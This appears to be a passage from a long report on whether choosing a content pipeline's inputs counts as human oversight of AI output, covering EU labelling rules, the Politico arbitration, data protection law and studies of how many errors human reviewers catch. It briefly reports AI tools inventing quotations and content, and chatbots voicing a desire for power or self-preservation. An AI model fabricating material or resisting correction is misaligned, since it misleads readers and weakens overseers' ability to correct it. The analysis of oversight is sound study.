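Ouchi called a third mechanism the clan. A manager who promotes only workers deeply committed to the company's aims needs to watch the new foremen less. Hospitals depend heavily on this mechanism because measuring what each doctor or nurse contributes is nearly impossible. They rely on long training that teaches values as well as skills.

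Snell (1992), in *Control-Theory in Strategic Human-Resource Management*, used data from executives in 102 firms to examine three types of control: input control (selecting and training people), behaviour control (supervising how they work) and output control (measuring their results). Wright and Ulrich, in *A Road Well Travelled*, report that firms' use of all three depended on their strategic situation and on the information available to administrators. On this view, a firm that hires well is controlling its work, even if it does little to measure the results.

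Political scientists have made similar points about legislatures. In 1984, Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways for the US Congress to watch over government agencies. In "police patrols", Congress inspects a sample of the agencies' work. In "fire alarms", it gives citizens and interest groups the means to discover and challenge an agency's decisions, and waits for complaints. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress sensibly prefers fire alarms, and that scholars had mistaken this preference for neglect. In 1987, McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued that Congress steers agencies in advance by setting the procedures they must follow.

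These examples show that advance steering is control, but they don't refute the first premise. Ouchi wrote that commitment reduces the need for surveillance, but his foremen still checked each worker's output at the end of the day. Purchasing managers could sample the delivered goods. A fire alarm is a way to learn that something is going wrong, and the procedures Congress imposes also help, because requiring an agency to announce a rule before adopting it gives opponents time to raise the alarm.

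Snell also uses "input control" in a different sense, to mean that a firm chooses who does the work. The closest equivalent in a content pipeline is choosing and testing the model, while picking the bus audit is more like assigning a task. Snell and Ouchi would give little support to an employer who hired at random but assigned tasks with great care.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) makes a better case for oversight in advance. It argues that approving every action of an AI agent would defeat the purpose of having one, and that people who look only at overall patterns may notice harm too late. The person in charge should therefore set out beforehand the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, what it should weigh and when it must hand a decision back.

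Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. Over a week it declines several meetings, each for a good reason, but the refusals fall disproportionately on students asking for supervision. The research leader cares about mentoring and would never have approved that pattern, but she hadn't written this priority down because she hadn't realised she needed to.

She finds out only by inspecting what the agent did, and Baum and colleagues count this inspection as part of oversight. They describe a repeating cycle in which a person writes the conditions, lets the agent work, inspects the results and revises the conditions. If people carry out these steps only as a formality, Baum and colleagues call it "oversight theatre". Baum and Laux similarly treat a choice that nobody can revisit while the system is in use as part of its design, not as a form of correction. So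 even this defence of advance oversight includes the first premise.

Whether input control counts as oversight is partly a dispute about a word, since both sides can agree that choosing subjects carefully prevents harm. The word still matters because someone who hears that a site has human oversight will probably assume that a person there could notice a false story, and would be mistaken if people only chose the subjects.

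### A chooser who hears about mistakes

The second premise faces a different objection. Suppose readers complain about garbled percentages, and the person who picks documents stops picking audits. That person has never read a summary and acts only by choosing inputs, but has learned of a fault and responded to it, which seems to close the feedback loop.

It is closed, and the objection is correct that this is oversight. But the person learned about the outputs from the complaints, and according to the second premise, choosing inputs can't provide that information. Without the complaints, the person would have gone on picking audits. A person can therefore oversee a pipeline by controlling only its inputs, provided that they get information about its outputs from some source.

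Such a person can't protect people who read the faulty summaries before the complaints arrived. Dropping audits protects only future readers. Baum and Laux make the same distinction about periodic reviews, which correct the process but not the decision already made. Gaube and colleagues call the two kinds of oversight real-time and systemic. In their medical example, a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient, while a system designer tracks the AI's performance over many patients and eventually retrains it.

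Item-level oversight of a content pipeline means being able to find and stop a fault in a particular output before it does harm. Pipeline-level oversight means being able to notice that the system as a whole is failing, and to correct or stop it. Input control alone gives a person neither ability. Adding a complaints channel can provide pipeline-level oversight, but a person who has one may still be unable to protect any reader from the bus summary.

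The quality of this oversight depends on the feedback readers send. Passengers can tell a newspaper that a bus route it reported as cut still exists, but few readers will check a summary against page 31 of an audit. A lack of complaints is also hard to interpret. It may mean that the stories are accurate, that hardly anyone reads them, or that none of their readers can tell whether they are accurate.

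### Three test cases

An editor who assigns stories to a trusted reporter and never reads them is an awkward case for the argument, because many people would say the editor is doing the job properly. The editor is delegating, which means handing over a task along with some freedom to decide how to do it. The editor is also exercising pipeline-level oversight if they talk to the reporter, hear from the people in the stories and would find out about a serious mistake. An editor who hears nothing after assigning the stories is only trusting the reporter, even if that trust is deserved.

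Even so, a reporter who receives an assignment with the source document missing will ask for it, whereas Berlingske's AI tool made up quotations. Baum and colleagues point out that employees absorb an organisation's values through training and experience, and that a manager can ask them whether they see why something matters and correct a misunderstanding in conversation. But nobody can rely on a conversation to change how an AI agent will behave later. Good past articles are therefore not enough reason for an editor to trust a model as they would a reporter.

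Suppose a programmer tests a template thoroughly, finds no faults, and never looks at it or its output again. Every item may be correct for years. The test was a real inspection, and it gives better grounds for confidence than choosing topics does. But once the programmer has left, nobody would learn of a failure. If a company splits its shares, as Netflix did in 2015, the template may publish false figures until somebody outside objects. So the template is well designed and probably safer than many language-model pipelines with a distracted reviewer, but nobody oversees it. The Associated Press did more with its earnings stories, because it kept collecting and tracing errors after editors stopped reading every draft.

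The third case is a supplier that replaces the language model overnight without telling the editor who picks the documents. The editor chooses the same kinds of documents the next morning, under the same instructions. Suppose the new model adds errors to 20% of items instead of 10%. With source errors still at 2%, the share of flawed items rises from 11.8% to

1 − (0.98)(0.80) = 0.216

or 216 items out of 1,000 instead of 118. The editor's working day is exactly as before, which is what the second premise predicts. If the editor had learned the old model's weaknesses, that knowledge is now out of date, so the editor may no longer meet the tracing condition either.

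Complaints would help, but slowly. If readers report one flawed item in 20, the editor can expect about 6 complaints per 1,000 items with the old model and about 11 with the new one. Even with the old model, the editor would receive 11 or more about 4% of the time by chance, assuming that complaints arrive independently. At 100 items a day, collecting this evidence would take ten days, and roughly 200 flawed items would have gone out by then. An editor who reads 50 items a day against their sources would probably notice much sooner. The editor could also ask the supplier to announce changes of model, which would warn of the risk but not reveal any errors.

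### Anthropic's list of principles

The abstract of *Constitutional AI* (2022), a well-known paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a list of rules or principles as the only human oversight in training a chatbot to be less harmful. The researchers wrote a short list of principles, which they called a constitution, and used no human labels that marked answers as harmful. A model criticised and rewrote its own answers in light of these principles. A model then compared pairs of answers and picked the one that fitted a principle better, and the researchers used those choices to train the chatbot further.

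The list is a set of standing instructions. It gave the researchers control over thousands of judgments they never read, but they couldn't use it to find out whether the training had worked. They learned that by testing the result, including by asking people to compare different models' answers. The statement therefore fairly describes where the training signal about harm came from, but it leaves out part of how people oversaw the project.

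A follow-up paper, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023), described the method more carefully, as replacing human feedback with feedback from AI models that rely only on written principles. The researchers found that the principles worked well for suppressing subtler problems, such as a chatbot's stated desire for power or self-preservation. They also concluded that a single general principle could partly replace a long list. They could compare the two approaches only because they examined how the trained models behaved.

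By 2026, Anthropic was using "oversight" in a sense much closer to that of Sterz and colleagues. In the much longer constitution it published that January, Anthropic asks its Claude models not to undermine appropriate human efforts to oversee and correct AI. Its reason is that training is imperfect, so a model may end up with mistaken beliefs or flawed values despite the written principles, and people need to be able to notice and correct this.

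## How regulators, an arbitrator and data protection law define human review

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required publishers to label text that an AI system has generated or altered if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. The text is exempt if it has had human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it.

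The Act doesn't define review or editorial control. The European Commission explained how it understands both terms in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which it issued on 20 July, thirteen days before the rule took effect.

### Which texts and publishers the labelling rule covers

A text counts as published if a fairly large number of unrelated people can access it, whether or not they pay. Public interest is also broad and covers public services, health, consumer safety, science and any economic or cultural development that people might debate. The summary of the bus audit clearly qualifies. It closely resembles one of the European Commission's examples, an AI summary on a newspaper's website of an article about a town council's decision. The rule does not cover AI-written fantasy novels or a news summary that a chatbot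 shows only to the person who asked for it.

The duty to label falls on the "deployer", meaning whoever uses the AI system under their own authority. This means taking responsibility for the decision to use the system and for how it is used, and doesn't require technical control. A publisher who rents a model and types in topics is therefore a deployer. A publisher outside the EU can also be a deployer if it directs or authorises distribution in the EU.

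### Examining the substance

Points 133 to 138 of the guidelines cover the exception. The European Commission defines human review as the "deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by at least one person with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. The review must at least include checking the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editorial entity, such as an editor-in-chief, has authority to approve, alter or reject the substance of the text, for reasons such as a wrong fact or an untrustworthy source.

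An unused power to reject stories seems unlikely to count as editorial control, which the Commission describes as control "exercised in practice". It looks much more like the things the Commission says can't satisfy either the review or the control condition: spelling and grammar checks, the mere existence of an editorial policy, automated review, and quick approval by someone who hasn't engaged with the content. So although the word "or" between review and control seems to let a publisher qualify without reading anything, Merket, for instance, probably couldn't rely on his power to reject any RuntimeWire story if he never used it.

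The exception also lapses if an AI system makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off, and the publisher then has to treat the result as AI-generated text again. This matters for pipelines that shorten, translate or re-headline stories automatically at the last step. If an agent's last step is to rephrase the whole draft, an editor has to read the article after that step.

Three of the Commission's examples fail the test:

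- a website that posts AI-generated articles on EU policy without any deliberate human review or editorial control
- AI-generated articles that a second AI system reviews and edits, and that a human editor then checks only superficially for grammar
- a self-published, AI-generated book on climate change that no competent person has reviewed

The second example is the most informative because it has both an automated check and a human in the loop. A company with this workflow could truthfully advertise that an editor sees every article.

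The examples that pass include an AI-supported translation that a person has reviewed and AI-generated safety warnings that a public official approves before they go out. The warnings are a slightly awkward case because the Commission doesn't describe what the official does before approving them. An official who barely glanced at a flood warning would presumably fail for the same reason as the grammar-checking editor.

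### Applying the test to a publisher who only picks topics

Someone who hands over the bus audit but never sees the summary has not examined the summary's substance, so the publisher would have to label it. Other ways of handling the summary have the following results.

| What happens to the bus summary | Can the publisher leave off the label? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| An editor picks the audit and reads nothing afterwards | No | Nobody has examined the text |
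| An editor also writes a rule that every figure needs its year | No | A policy is not a review |
| A second model compares the summary with the audit | No | Automated review doesn't count |
| An editor reads the summary closely but never opens the audit | Probably not | Nobody has checked the facts |
| An editor who knows the subject checks the figures against the audit and can reject the text | Yes, if somebody holds editorial responsibility | A person has examined the substance |
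| The same editor does this, and a model then rewrites the text | No | The AI changed it after sign-off |

The second row involves some interpretation, because the guidelines mention editorial policies, not prompts. A prompt has a more direct effect than a written policy, since the software acts on it every time. But both are standing instructions, and neither is evidence that a person looked at the text.

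The fourth row requires more than many people mean by review. It calls for fact-checking, so the editor has to compare the summary with something else as well as read it closely.

The test also applies to each item separately. An outlet that reads one summary in fifty could leave the label off that one but would have to label the other 49. Tucson Daily Brief, if the rule applied to it, would have to label the routine items it publishes automatically, but not the town hall stories that its founder edits and fact-checks. Berlingske's rule about reworking AI output would not have exempted its article with the invented professors if the article had appeared after August, because nobody followed the rule.

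Choosing the input comes closer to meeting the other condition, editorial responsibility. The European Commission defines this as ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, and wants the public to be able to find the responsible person or organisation easily. It also wants the term read in line with EU media law, which defines editorial responsibility partly as effective control over "the selection of programmes or press publications". This refers to selecting what to publish, so it fits an editor who chooses among finished stories better than one who chooses documents for a machine to summarise.

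The exception requires both conditions. Salmeri, the publisher of Redazione Zero, could well hold editorial responsibility for every article on the site, but he would still need the label because none of them has had human review.

### What the labelling rule leaves alone

A publisher that fails the test can keep publishing unread articles if it labels them. Readers must be able to see the label clearly and without effort, no later than when they first see the text. According to the European Commission's Q&A page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, fines for breaking the rule can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Labelling costs almost nothing, unlike checking every story against its source, so many high-volume publishers will probably choose to label. Telling readers that software wrote the bus summary may make them more careful, but it won't correct the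 reversed percentages.

The guidelines are also non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A court could accept a lighter review than the Commission does, such as an editor reading every article for plausibility without checking sources.

To show that they comply, companies can sign a voluntary code that the European Commission released in June 2026, the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Commitment 4 of its section on labelling requires signatories that want to use the exception to have a policy for review or editorial control before publication. The policy must identify who holds editorial responsibility and describe the measures and staff devoted to review, but it does not have to document individual reviews. Media companies that already follow professional standards under media law can rely on their existing procedures.

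There are decent reasons not to require a log of who read what. It would burden small newsrooms, and the drafters wanted to protect editorial independence and journalists' sources. But without a log, an inspector looking into a false, unlabeled article may find a sound policy and an editor who remembers reading the piece, and no record of whether the editor did.

An inspector can use the description of staff to estimate how much time was available for review. Quartz published at least 52 AI-assisted articles under one byline in a day. One person doing nothing else for eight hours would have about nine minutes (480 / 52) to write and check each article. That may be enough time to check a short item with two figures, but it is not enough for a 60-page audit.

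### The Politico arbitration

In the United States, the closest thing to a ruling on these questions comes from a labour dispute. The PEN Guild, the NewsGuild unit that represents journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News, ratified its first contract in 2024. Its AI clause covers AI that Politico or its employees use to supplement or assist newsgathering, "such as the collection, organization, recording or maintenance of information", as quoted in MediaPost's *AI Fail*. The clause requires any such use to comply with Politico's standards of journalistic ethics and "involve human oversight", but it does not define oversight.

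The contract also requires the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before it introduces AI tools that would materially affect journalists' duties or could lead to layoffs.

The union objected to two tools. One wrote live homepage summaries of the 2024 Democratic National Convention and that year's vice-presidential debate. In NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO's AI Violations* (2025), the union alleged that a summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which the newsroom's style guide bars, and credited political actions to the wrong people. The union also said Politico had quietly removed the errors instead of correcting them in the usual way.

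The other tool, Report Builder, went live in March 2025. It let paying subscribers request reports of about 500 words on policy subjects. As with the Washington Post's podcasts, the customer picked the topic and the publisher limited the input to its own journalism, in this case Politico's archive. According to Tani (2025), in *Politico's AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says*, one report described the overturning of Roe v. Wade, the ruling that had protected abortion rights nationwide, as a future possibility. The Supreme Court had overturned it in 2022, after Politico broke the news that it was about to do so.

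A member of staff also asked the tool what two nonexistent groups, the Basket Weavers Guild and the League of Left-Handed Plumbers, were lobbying Congress about. The tool's output described the weavers as worried about data privacy and the plumbers as supporting a tax break on tips. The question deliberately included a false premise, so bad input partly explains the error. But subscribers will sometimes get a name wrong by accident, and a tool that lets them choose the topic has to handle false premises.

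In its defence, Politico's management compared Report Builder to a search engine for Politico's existing reporting and pointed out that the tool's users were told it was still in testing. TokenRing's *Landmark AI Arbitration Victory* (2025) reports that management also argued that the live summaries were not newsgathering. The clause gives this argument some support, because its examples concern gathering and organising information, not publishing it.

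At the hearing in July 2025, Joe Schatz, the deputy editor-in-chief, was asked whether he would publish some of Report Builder's faulty output as articles. He said no, because it did "not reflect reality". But he argued that the newsroom's standards did not apply to the tool because it sat "outside the newsroom", since product and engineering teams had built it and editorial staff did not review its output. Roush (2025) relates this in *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn't be held to editorial standards*, drawing on Nieman Lab's report on the transcript.

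If a tool falls outside the newsroom because nobody reviews its output, the clause would require human oversight only for tools that already have it. A company could then avoid the requirement by making sure that no journalist looks at the output. Schatz's point has some force from the customer's side, since nobody expects an editor to have read a page of search results. But Report Builder's output didn't look like search results, because it had headlines and cited journalists' bylined work.

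The arbitrator ruled for the union on 26 November 2025. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), he found that Politico had introduced both tools without the required notice, bargaining or human oversight. Politico had published the live summaries without human editing and outside its normal content system, and Report Builder's reports had no editorial review. He concluded that AI was clearly faster, but that "as used in these instances" it could not yet match human work on accuracy and accountability. Techdirt's *Politico's Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI* adds that he described some of Report Builder's material as "erroneous and even absurd".

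The NewsGuild was a party to the case, so its summary of the findings deserves some caution. MediaPost's account differs on one point, describing the live-summary tool as under editorial control but updating so fast that editors could barely keep up. The two accounts may be compatible, since editors formally in charge of a feed would leave much of it unedited if they couldn't read it as quickly as it changed.

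Politico did not publicly contest the result, and its chief executive and global editor-in-chief told staff that they respected the decision, in a statement printed in Ponsford's *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'* (2025). After months of negotiation, the company agreed in May 2026 to shut down Report Builder and not to revive the live summaries, as the union announced in NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) also reported that management had dismantled the tools.

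According to the union's account of the ruling, Politico had chosen excellent sources for Report Builder, and people had designed and configured both tools, but the arbitrator still found no human oversight. This suggests that he looked for oversight of the output rather than control over the inputs.

But according to the same account, neither tool had any editorial review, so the arbitrator didn't have to decide how much would have been enough. It remains open whether an editor who sampled one report in fifty, or who watched the live feed and could shut it off, would have satisfied the clause. The decision interprets one contract and doesn't bind other employers. It also rests partly on the missing notice, which would have put Politico in breach even if an editor had read every word. The parties negotiated the closure of the tools afterwards, so the case doesn't show that a tool without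 oversight must always be shut down.

Other contracts may produce different answers. The NewsGuild's president told Axios that 85 to 90 of the union's contracts have explicit provisions on AI. One at the publisher Ziff Davis, which reached a tentative agreement with its union in July 2024, is more precise than Politico's. Nieman Lab quotes it as requiring that AI-generated content be made "at the direction of and with the editorial review of human beings" who have editing responsibilities. Picking the topic and writing the prompt would count as direction, but the contract also requires review, so a manager could not argue that one includes the other.

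Whether Report Builder breaks a rule also depends on that rule's scope. A report that only the subscriber who requested it can see resembles the chatbot summary that the European Commission treats as outside Article 50(4). Politico might therefore not have had to label the reports for European readers under that article, even though its use of the tool in Washington broke its contract with its staff.

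### Decisions about people

In EU data protection law, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented. Most news summaries don't involve decisions about people, but other content pipelines do. Suppose a recruiter types in a job applicant's name, and an agent searches the web, writes a two-page profile and ends it with "interview" or "reject". If the software then sends the rejections itself, the question is whether typing in the name is enough human involvement to keep the decision from being "based solely on automated processing".

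Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, a company can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by "fabricating human involvement". The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data, which the recruiter who types a name and reads nothing does not do.

Putting a person at the end of the process may not be enough either. SCHUFA, a German agency, calculates credit scores for lenders. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to give someone a loan. The same could apply to a company that sells applicant profiles if employers mostly follow the recommendations in them.

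The United Kingdom rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can make regulations on which kinds of involvement are meaningful. The phrase "in the taking of the decision" matters most for input control, because it requires human involvement in the decision itself, not just in the preparations for it.

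The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, had already addressed the point in guidance on the earlier law. It advised that a process might still be solely automated if a person enters the data and a system then makes the decision. The process is not solely automated if somebody weighs up and interprets the result before applying it. In one of its examples, a manager reviews data from an automatic clocking-in system and then decides to warn an employee about lateness.

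The regulator's cautious "might" seems right in some cases. For example, a recruiter may use a simple rule that rejects anyone with less than three years' experience. She has to work out how many years to enter for an applicant who spent eighteen months freelancing and a year on parental leave, and the number she enters determines the outcome. She has in effect made the decision, as with a template whose output follows directly from its data. With the agent that writes profiles, however, the recruiter supplies only a name, and the agent could find the criminal record of someone else with that name without her ever knowing.

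Like the labelling rule, the UK's 2025 Act doesn't ban automation that fails its test for human review. It allows most solely automated decisions if the organisation tells people about them and lets them make their case, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. The rules are stricter for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The EU's Article 22 is generally stricter because it prohibits automated decisions with serious effects unless an exception applies.

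### Input quality and oversight as separate duties

The clearest legal separation between choosing inputs and overseeing a system is in the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment and credit scoring but not news writing, so these rules would apply to the recruiter's agent but not to ordinary news pipelines.

Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Most of these abilities concern the output or the running system, and none is the ability to choose the inputs.

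Article 26(2) requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Under Article 26(4), the organisation must also ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, to the extent that it controls those data. This duty applies "without prejudice" to the oversight duty, so meeting it does not reduce what the organisation must do on oversight. An employer that feeds its system carefully chosen, up-to-date CVs has met the input requirement, but must still appoint somebody who can overrule the result.

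These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

### Wikipedia's deletion rule

In August 2025, volunteer editors of the English-language Wikipedia adopted a rule that lets administrators delete certain machine-written pages immediately, without the usual discussion. It applies to pages with signs that any reasonable human review would have removed. These signs include references to works that don't exist, citations unrelated to the subject, and text addressed to the person who typed the prompt, such as an offer to expand the article.

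Administrators can therefore infer from the page itself that nobody read it, without a policy document or a log. The rule works only when the evidence is that blatant. A page that reversed the bus figures but cited the audit correctly would show none of these signs.

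## How many errors human reviewers catch, and at what cost

The labelling rule and the Politico ruling both depend on whether a person examined the output, but neither requires that person to find a set number of errors. A reviewer's catch rate is the share of errors they detect. Newsrooms rarely know theirs, because an error that everyone missed leaves no record. Researchers can measure it by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers find.

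### Checking figures against a table

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran an experiment that closely resembles the bus case. They asked 2,784 people in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each participant saw ten tables, one at a time, each with a value that an AI had supposedly read from it, and judged whether the value was right. The researchers had chosen the values themselves, imitating errors that language models had made in earlier work. They scored the answers for the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong value.

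Participants caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of values taken from the wrong cell of the table, such as a figure for the wrong year, a mistake much like the one in the bus summary. When spotting the error required understanding how companies must define their emissions, they caught only 31%. One value was correct, but recognising this took specialist knowledge, and 79% of participants rejected it.

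Beck and colleagues also tested ways to make people more careful. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. When participants had to supply the right value for each one they rejected, they rejected fewer values, both wrong and right. A newsroom that makes editors document every correction may therefore get fewer corrections. People who were sceptical of AI did better than enthusiasts because they let fewer errors pass.

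A reviewer of the bus summary might well do worse than these participants, who had the right table in front of them and only one figure to check. The participants also had good reason to keep looking, because more than half of the scored values were wrong. But a professional editor may bring more knowledge to the job than someone paid about £2 for ten tables.

Reviewers are also more likely to catch larger errors. *EduPanel* (2026), a study of language models that rate videos of teaching, planted false ratings among those shown to experts. The experts detected 29% of the false ratings that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off.

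### Confident reviewers who miss errors

Reviewers do worse when nothing looks wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people who knew Python six tasks each to complete with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied tests in two, and passed those tests but broke one of the written requirements in the other two. The researchers had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

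Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden faults, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, and from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers. Frequent users of AI agents did no better than others.

In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed the fault, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. An editor's confidence is therefore weak evidence that an article is sound. Time spent was a better guide. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went on repairs.

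A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults that came right after a failed test, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. With so few cases, the true drop could be much smaller. Still, reviewers of a pipeline that is right nine times out of ten will see many long runs of sound items.

Automation bias also affects experts who have the evidence in front of them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 80% and 20%.

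*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants answered reasoning questions and could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give some wrong answers. In the first experiment, people who consulted it followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time. People without a chatbot answered 46% of questions correctly, compared with 32% for those with a faulty one. The participants were looking for answers, not reviewing someone else's text, so the results don't show how many errors editors would catch.

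In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they had got it right. This raised the share of wrong answers that people rejected from 20% to 42%. Because the money and the feedback came together, their effects can't be separated, but Beck and colleagues' bonus had little effect, so the feedback may have mattered more. Newsroom reviewers get such feedback only if somebody finds the errors they missed and tells them.

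### CNET's 77 stories

In January 2023, the technology site CNET audited 77 articles, mostly about personal finance, that software had drafted and editors had checked before publication. CNET corrected 41 of them, or 53%. One gave the first-year earnings on $10,000 in a savings account at 3% as $10,300 instead of $300. CNET said that only a small number needed substantial corrections, and that others had faults such as incomplete company names and transposed numbers.

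The editors' catch rate can't be calculated from the audit, because nobody published a count of the errors they had removed beforehand. But a second, more suspicious reading turned up many errors that the first had missed. The savings error could be detected with simple arithmetic, without checking a source.

### Reviewers who already know the answer

Review seems to work much better at the Norwegian daily Bergens Tidende (Trattner, 2026, *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*). Its reporters publish 15 to 20 stories of their own a day, and an AI writes a short version of each finished story. The reporter checks the short version, then an editor does. Jan Stian Vold, the newspaper's development editor, estimates that the reporter needs a few seconds to a couple of minutes and the editor another minute or two. Writing the short version by hand takes a reporter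 three to five minutes.

Vold guesses that about one short version in ten needs a fix. Usually the grammar is clumsy, or the reporter thinks the most important point is missing. He says invented content is very rare, and as far as the newspaper knows, it has never published a critical mistake this way.

These figures are estimates, and the one in ten includes only faults that somebody noticed. Trattner also discloses that Bergens Tidende and its owner, Schibsted Media, help fund the research centre he directs. If Vold's figures are right, the AI saves a reporter one to five minutes per story, or 15 to 100 minutes a day across the newsroom.

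The check is quick because the reporter has just written the story and knows what belongs in the summary. Anyone else would first have to work out what a correct summary should say. Trattner contrasts the newspaper's check with a survey of 1,150 US employees, who reported spending nearly two hours on each piece of AI-generated work that looked finished but wasn't. The comparison is rough because those pieces were often longer than the summaries.

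A small medical trial gives a better idea of how long checking takes a reviewer who doesn't already know the source. For *CARE* (2026), clinicians compared AI-written summaries with their sources, marked important omissions and edited the summaries, which took about eight seconds per sentence of the source. If the 60-page bus audit has 20 sentences per page, a thorough check of a 150-word summary at that speed would take 2 hours and 40 minutes.

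An editor could instead look up only the two percentages, which might take a few minutes. This would expose the reversal but not the omission of the audit's main finding. *For the record*, a review of research on software that drafts clinical notes, points out that omissions are hard to spot because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent.

The same review contains some of the best evidence for human checking, which cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one AI draft recorded a splint that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from the draft deleted the error, and the least experienced left it in. This is a single error, but it fits the pattern that knowledgeable reviewers catch more.

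Review can take a long time even when the reviewer knows the subject. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes how errors and superfluous details in AI-drafted messages can leave physicians with more editing. Software can speed up checking by pointing to the relevant passages. In *HoT* (2025), people verified answers nearly 25% faster when highlights marked the supporting facts, though earlier research cited there found that poor highlights made people less accurate.

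If people control only the inputs, there may be nobody who knows the source well. A pipeline that finds and summarises documents saves labour largely because people don't have to read them, so checking the summaries later takes a lot of work. The check may also be less effective. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify.

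### Fifty stories a day

Quartz published 52 or more articles under one byline on 8 October 2026, a volume that leaves little time for this work. Waugh estimates the reporter's output at around 20,000 words a day, or about 385 words per article. At 240 words a minute, a person could still read every word in about 83 minutes.

If a person checks every article, reading takes 1.6 of the roughly nine minutes that an eight-hour day allows for each. If an article contains six facts worth checking, and each takes 50 to 70 seconds, about as long as Beck and colleagues' participants spent on a table, checking them takes another five to seven minutes. That leaves between half a minute and two and a half minutes for choosing the subject, operating the software and correcting mistakes.

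Most of the articles appear to be rewrites of material from elsewhere, so the reporter would also have to read the originals. Reading an original of the same length would take most or all of the remaining time. One person could hardly check all the articles properly in a normal working day, though other people may have helped and the articles may still be accurate.

### What a catch rate is worth

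In the invented batch of 1,000 items, 118 were flawed. If a reviewer catches 70% of them and corrects each one fully, the number left is

118 × (1 − 0.70) = 35.4

or about 35. Perfect sources would still leave 100 flawed items, so a reviewer needs a catch rate of only about 15% (18 / 118) to do as much good as a perfect chooser of sources.

This somewhat overstates how many errors the reviewer catches, because comparing a summary with the audit can't reveal that the audit itself is wrong. If the reviewer finds 70% of the system's errors but none of the source errors, 20 items with faulty sources and 29 others remain flawed, for a total of 49. With perfect sources, the same reviewer would leave 30 flawed items.

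Reviewers also introduce errors into sound items. Most participants rejected the correct emissions figure, and would have made it wrong by changing it. A reviewer who wrongly "corrected" 3% of the 882 sound items would add about 26 flawed items to the original 35.

Then there is the cost. At ten minutes an item, reviewing the batch takes 167 hours. With a 70% catch rate the reviewer finds about 83 flawed items, so each one costs about two hours of work. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the publisher would give to prevent one published error. Call this value V, measured in minutes of a reviewer's time. If p is the share of flawed items, c the catch rate and t the minutes spent on each item, review pays for itself when p × c × V is greater than t. The lowest worthwhile catch rate is therefore

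c = t / (pV)

The table below applies this to ten-minute reviews of two pipelines from the earlier example, ignoring damage to sound items and assuming every flaw is equally easy to find.

| What preventing one error is worth | Language model (11.8% flawed) | Well-tested template (2.1% flawed) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour of review | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |
| 3 hours | 47% | Never worthwhile |
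| 10 hours | 14% | 79% |
| 40 hours | 4% | 20% |

"Never worthwhile" means that even a reviewer who caught every error would cost more than the errors do. A publisher can reasonably review some subjects closely and leave others alone, because a false accusation against a named person justifies far more than 40 hours of review, while a misspelt street name may not justify one. The template column also helps to explain why the Associated Press stopped reading most of its earnings stories.

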